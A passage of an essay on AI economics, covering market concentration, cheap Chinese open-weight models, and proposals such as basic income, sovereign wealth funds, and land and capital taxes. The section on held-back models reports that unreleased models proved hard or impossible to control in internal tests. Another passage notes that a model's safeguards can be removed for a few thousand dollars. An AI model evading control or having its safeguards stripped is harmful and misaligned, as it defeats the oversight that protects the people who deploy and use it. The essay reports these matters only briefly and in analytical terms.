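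The cost of running the newest models on the same tests, however, rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more computation before answering. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also found that the price of cheap models halved about every 13 months, while the price of the most expensive ones showed no clear trend. Buyers who can wait pay much less. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol, from September 2026, nearly matches its GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Waiting is less attractive to someone whose opponent in court or business competitor already has the newest model.

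The market has also become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,000 for five equal companies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that this measure fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, grew from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market.

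Profits are modest for companies with so few rivals. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% to 15%. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That is evidence of competition, but a company may accept low profits while it is growing and raise prices later.

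Much of AI companies' revenue goes to whoever supplies their computers. Figures from Sacra, a research firm, imply that Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Anthropic attributed the increase to expensive short-term computing contracts. While computers remain scarce, AI companies competing for them can push up the price, and the computers' owners may keep part of the savings that would otherwise have reached customers.

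### Cheap Chinese models

The strongest competition below the frontier comes from China. American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), published by the news site The Record. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told Congress they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

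Companies that use free Chinese models still pay for the computers that run them. Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States, so Chinese computing subsidies don't explain why running them is cheap. Subsidies may explain why developers can afford to give the models away. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and get support from state funds and state-owned shareholders.

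The supply of new free models could therefore end. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Companies could keep using the versions they had downloaded under the old terms, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones. Switching also takes time. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system.

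American policy could reduce competition too. Smalley reports that the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an American programme to develop open-weight models, which could replace some of the lost competition.

If Airbnb uses a free AI model, its guests benefit only if rival booking sites force it to lower its fees, or if the service improves. If an AI company passed on half of a saving to the businesses that used its model, and they passed on half of that to their customers, the customers would get a quarter of the original saving.

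### Models that companies hold back

Competition at the frontier is harder to judge, because some of the strongest models aren't for sale. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely, and staff have debated whether to keep future ones for internal use. One option is to sell products for business, science and mathematics while the most capable AI stays inside the company.

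These reports are not evidence that either company is holding models back to raise prices. Mills's sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety by releasing them. But holding models back could have a similar effect on competition whatever the motive, because customers can't compare a model they can't use and rivals can't learn from its answers. The price of public models also doesn't show what a company gains from using a better one itself.

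Outsiders can still benefit from what an unreleased model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and anyone can now build on the proof. Anthropic chose to share that result, but it could have kept a more profitable discovery secret.

Investors may have little say in such decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a share that gives a company belonging to its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. A separate trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic's legal form also requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, so its directors could hold back a profitable model or charge less than they could. Outsiders would have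 to trust the directors' judgement about which of these served the public.

Rivals may limit how long any company can keep an ability to itself. In September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House committees. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing could remove the Chinese model's safeguards. A five-month lead could grow much larger, however, if the company used the time to have its AI build a better successor.

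## How the gains could be spread, and what would make that last

Trammell and Ho order the proposals for supporting people without wages by how much control each would give those people over the capital that produces the income. The table starts with the proposal that would give them the least control.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners who choose to give | The same owners | The owners stop giving |
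| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | The legislature | A new law cuts the payment |
| State-owned fund | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers | The fund's managers and the government that appoints them | The government keeps or spends the returns |
| Individually held capital | Companies or taxpayers | Each shareholder | People sell their shares, or the state seizes them |
| Capital with an off switch | Companies or taxpayers | Each holder, who can stop a machine | The controllers disable the switches |

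### Gifts and cheques

Owners might all give away some of their gains because each expects the others to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since any disruption to relations among the owners could end the giving.

Companies have also changed their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and promised anything above that to the charity that controlled it. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the charity a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. The charity may end up with more or less under the new terms, but OpenAI replaced the original ones before there was any windfall to share.

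A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Widerquist (2026) says in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that Musk's "universal high income" is the same idea under another name. Widerquist and a colleague estimate that a payment just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of national income, down from over 9% half a century ago. That figure applies to a country where most people have other income. If nobody had wages, far more people would need the full payment.

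Widerquist also doubts Musk's suggestion that the government could keep creating money to pay for it. Sooner or later, the government would have to tax the rich so that they spent less, or prices would rise.

Imas is more worried about who would control the payments. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he told Patel that people who depend on a cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. Today they can at least sell their labour if a government cuts their benefits.

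### Funds that the state owns

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund every year since 1982. The constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund and protects the capital, but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000.

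Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it makes no direct payments to individuals. The central bank manages it under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. Governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, and the money goes into the ordinary budget for services such as hospitals and schools. Parliament could vote to spend more. The fund invests only abroad, so a country without AI companies could copy it and buy shares in other countries' companies. However, a hostile foreign government could freeze or tax those shares.

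Several American proposals from 2026 would set up a similar fund with shares in AI companies. Fortune reported that OpenAI suggested one in April that would pay its returns to citizens. AI companies would provide part of the starting capital. According to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company.

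A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would take ten times as much, requiring the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

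Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay each person about $100. Either payment would require the companies to distribute a lot of cash, and some of them are still losing money. If the fund instead raised the money by selling 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

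The bill has not become law. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead, but as of July the White House had published no details.

A government that owned shares in AI companies would also have a reason to protect their profits. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and notes that the government would gain if such companies grew. The American Action Forum opposes state shareholding and expects it to protect established firms from competition. Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that this protection is partly why AI companies are interested in the idea.

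Sharing a monopoly's profits would not fully make up for its high prices. In the earlier example of a monopolist with no costs, the high price left buyers 3,750 worse off than under competition, while the company made a profit of 2,500. Even if the state owned the whole company and gave all the profit back, the public would still be 1,250 worse off.

A fund would also give the government votes in the companies. Trammell and Ho think an active, democratically run fund might in some ways give citizens more say over companies than scattered individual shareholders would have. But if elections stopped working, the same votes would help a ruler control the machines.

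### Shares that people hold themselves

Altman's 2021 plan, the American Equity Fund, would have given all adults company shares and cash. To fund this, each year large companies would pay a tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Altman estimated that within a decade, 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year, or around $3.4 trillion in total.

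If people kept all their shares, they would own about 22% of the companies after ten years and half after 27. The tax would take a smaller fraction of the owners' income as returns rose. If companies earned 5% of their value a year, the 2.5% tax would equal half of their profits, but if they earned 25%, it would equal a tenth.

The Trump administration has also discussed a version of individual ownership. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that one idea was to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts" instead of a state fund.

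Shares that people own individually are harder for a government to take away than a benefit, because it would have to confiscate property from millions of voters. But people can still lose their shares by selling them. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho therefore mention limits on selling shares and, for a basic income, limits on borrowing against future payments.

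It's also hard to know which shares to hand out. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an obscure robotics company took over the economy. A fund of shares in every listed company would reduce that risk, but it would exclude companies that stayed private. Imas added that shares would not help someone who lost a job within six months, so he expects governments will need several policies at once.

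The government could instead pay everyone cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not want to. People who are used to living on wages might save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners.

The most extreme proposal would give each citizen part of the equipment itself, with a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then stop production much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad design would be very dangerous. If any one of a power station's 100,000 owners could switch it off, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on a given day, the station would shut down on 63% of days. Requiring a tenth of the owners to agree would prevent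 most accidents and still allow a strike.

The switches would also have to cover new machines. If the number of machines doubled every year and the new ones had no switches, only about 3% of all machines would have one after five years.

### What a tax on land could raise

All of these schemes except philanthropy need money or shares from somebody, and land is the obvious place to start. A land tax doesn't change the supply of land and, as Trammell and Patel point out, can't drive it abroad. But nobody would want to own an acre taxed at more than its rent.

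Suppose a plot earns a rent of R = $4,000 a year and buyers want a return of r = 4% after tax. If the tax rate on the plot's value is t, then its price and the tax revenue are

Price = R/(r + t)

Revenue = tR/(r + t)

| Tax on the plot's value each year | Price | Revenue | Share of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2.5% | $61,500 | $1,540 | 38% |
| 10% | $28,600 | $2,860 | 71% |
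| 50% | $7,400 | $3,700 | 93% |

Revenue from the tax never exceeds the rent, however high the rate. Current owners bear the loss in value as soon as buyers expect the tax, so many homeowners would oppose it.

Natural resources earn about 5% of income, so that is roughly the most a tax on them could raise. Including urban land would raise that limit, but Trammell and Patel expect it to add less if companies can put their machines anywhere. Officials would also struggle to separate the value of the land itself from the value of what people have added to it, such as a farm's irrigation system.

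Even a land tax that raised only 5% of output could be enough to keep everyone comfortable. If output per person grew twentyfold and the tax still raised the same share, it could pay everyone today's average income. It would do little about inequality, because the owners of machines would keep nearly all the rest. A land tax would be most useful if land became the main bottleneck and its owners received most of the income, as Henry George feared, because it could then raise much more.

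### What a tax on capital would cost

Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality by taxing capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. This tax could raise much more revenue than a land tax, but it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on better technology, so lower saving does limited damage in the long run. In an automated economy, machines would build more machines, so every dollar that owners consume or pay in tax instead of investing would reduce the growth rate.

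For example, suppose machines earn 20% a year, owners reinvest what is left after tax, and the government gives the tax revenue to people to spend. A 50% tax on profits cuts growth from 20% to 10%, while a 10% tax cuts it to 18%. In the first year, people receive five times as much under the higher tax. After about 23 years they receive more under the lower tax, and after 40 years they receive more than three times as much. A family that needs food now can't wait 23 years, but it might prefer a moderate tax once its basic needs are covered.

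The government could avoid some of the loss by investing the revenue in a public fund. Owners who expected higher taxes might still save less and spend more.

A flat tax on consumption would not have that effect, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. Combined with a payment to everyone, it could also help the poor a good deal. With a 20% tax on spending and a $10,000 payment, someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and gains $6,000 overall, while someone who spends $1 million loses $190,000. Gale told the GovAI seminar that such a combination could be more progressive than the income tax. But he also said it doesn't reach people who save their money to found a dynasty, and in Trammell and Patel's view, those people would end up owning nearly everything.

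Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances heavily and adding to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby. People would have spent about half of the money they leave to their heirs if they had lived longer. They weren't saving it for their children, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital.

In The Manila Times, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, proposes a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth a person or small group may hold. He doesn't say what the limit should be. A limit alone would not give non-owners anything. If nobody could hold more than 0.01% of the world's wealth, 10,000 people could still own all of it.

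### Why one country would struggle to tax capital alone

Owners can avoid a wealth tax by hiding what they own or moving it. Gale expects people to shift money from taxed assets into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman preferred taxing companies because their share prices make their value hard to hide and because they can pay in shares.

Moving capital to another country is harder to prevent. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor leaves the existing machines there but puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes most of a decade for the second country to have twice as much capital as the first. At 100% a year, it takes less than a year. The shift is faster if machines wear out quickly, because the investor can choose not to replace them.

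Once factories no longer needed skilled workers nearby, owners could also build them almost anywhere with energy and materials, including international waters or space.

A one-off tax is harder to escape, because it can apply to wealth that people already have. California's Proposition 40, which went before voters in November 2026, proposed a single 5% tax on billionaires' wealth (TIME, 2026). The California Budget & Policy Center explains that the tax would apply to people who lived in the state at the beginning of 2026, so leaving later would not exempt them. The center expected a court challenge. Investors may still stay away if they think a government will repeat the tax. Critics of the Sanders bill predict that it would push AI companies abroad, according to Columbia Gorge News.

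If all countries taxed capital at similar rates, owners would have little reason to move it. Rich countries have sometimes forced others to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its bank secrecy. The threat worked because the Swiss needed access to a much larger economy.

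Trammell and Patel fear that such threats would fail after full automation. Tax havens stay small today because they have few workers, but one full of robots could keep growing. Suppose a haven starts with 1% of the world's capital and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 20%. Its capital would match the rest of the world's in about 21 years, and it could then ignore sanctions or threaten the countries that imposed them. Other countries would have to act early, even though each would be tempted to stay out of the agreement to attract investment.

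AI might help by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment more credible. Trammell and Patel call that hope tenuous and consider redistribution between countries even more utopian. A country without AI companies might do better to buy foreign shares while it can still afford them.

### Cash and things in fixed supply

Once governments have raised the money, they have to decide whether to pay it out as cash or provide things directly. Cash works well for goods that machines can make more of, such as clothes, because factories can meet the extra demand. It works less well for homes near the centre of a city. The number of homes is fixed, so if everyone has more to spend, the rent goes up and the landlords get the extra money.

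Cash can still change who gets those homes. Suppose one person has an income of 100, nine others have 1 each, and they all spend the same fraction of their income on renting land. The nine get about 8% of the land. Doubling every income doubles the rent and leaves their share at 8%. But if the government taxes the rich person 45 and gives each of the others 5, the nine get nearly half of the land. As in Song's model, the poor gain land only because the rich person loses some.

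A government could also provide homes itself. If it bought 300 of a city's 1,000 central homes and let them by lottery to people who owned no capital, 300 families could live there no matter how much the rich were willing to pay. Three hundred other households would have to live elsewhere, unless the city built upwards. Trammell and Ho use the term "universal basic services" for the broader idea that the state provides everything people need, including food and housing. Altman distrusts this approach and told the seminar that institutions are mostly wrong about what people need.

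Tenants in public housing would also depend on the government, much like people living on government payments. Families that owned their land would be safer, because rising rents would make them richer. But children born after the land had been shared out would have to inherit some or buy it from its owners.

A land tax can make cash payments more effective. If rents rise because everyone has more money, the tax collects part of the increase, and the government can pay it out again. This stops landlords from keeping the whole benefit, though it doesn't create more land.

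### Whether to act before labour loses its power

If democracy rests partly on workers' power to strike and rebel, people should secure a share of the capital while employers and governments still need them. Trammell and Ho warn that the politically possible options may narrow even as technology makes more schemes feasible. Gradual schemes also need to start early. Under Altman's plan, for example, the public would own only about 12% of the companies after five years.

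Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution will be easier once a democracy no longer has to reward hard work. Today a heavy tax on AI companies might discourage the researchers and investors those companies still depend on, and no one yet knows which companies will matter most. Trammell and Patel also think it is hopeless to try to keep human labour necessary forever, since replacing it would become more and more profitable.

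The reply is a good reason to leave the highest taxes until later, but only if voters will still be able to impose them then. A country could give everyone a small stake now, with a tax rate that rises as labour's share of income falls. That would do little harm to investment today, and the owners would have to get an existing law repealed to avoid paying. They might succeed. Alaska's governor halved a dividend even though it went to nearly every voter in the state.

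How quickly workers lose their power could matter as much as when governments act. Imas told Patel that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would become a national emergency, and that governments can spend quickly in an emergency, as they did during the Covid pandemic. He is more worried about a slow decline. American telephone companies gradually automated their operators' work from about 1920 to 1940. Most of the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay, and no crisis forced the government to help them.
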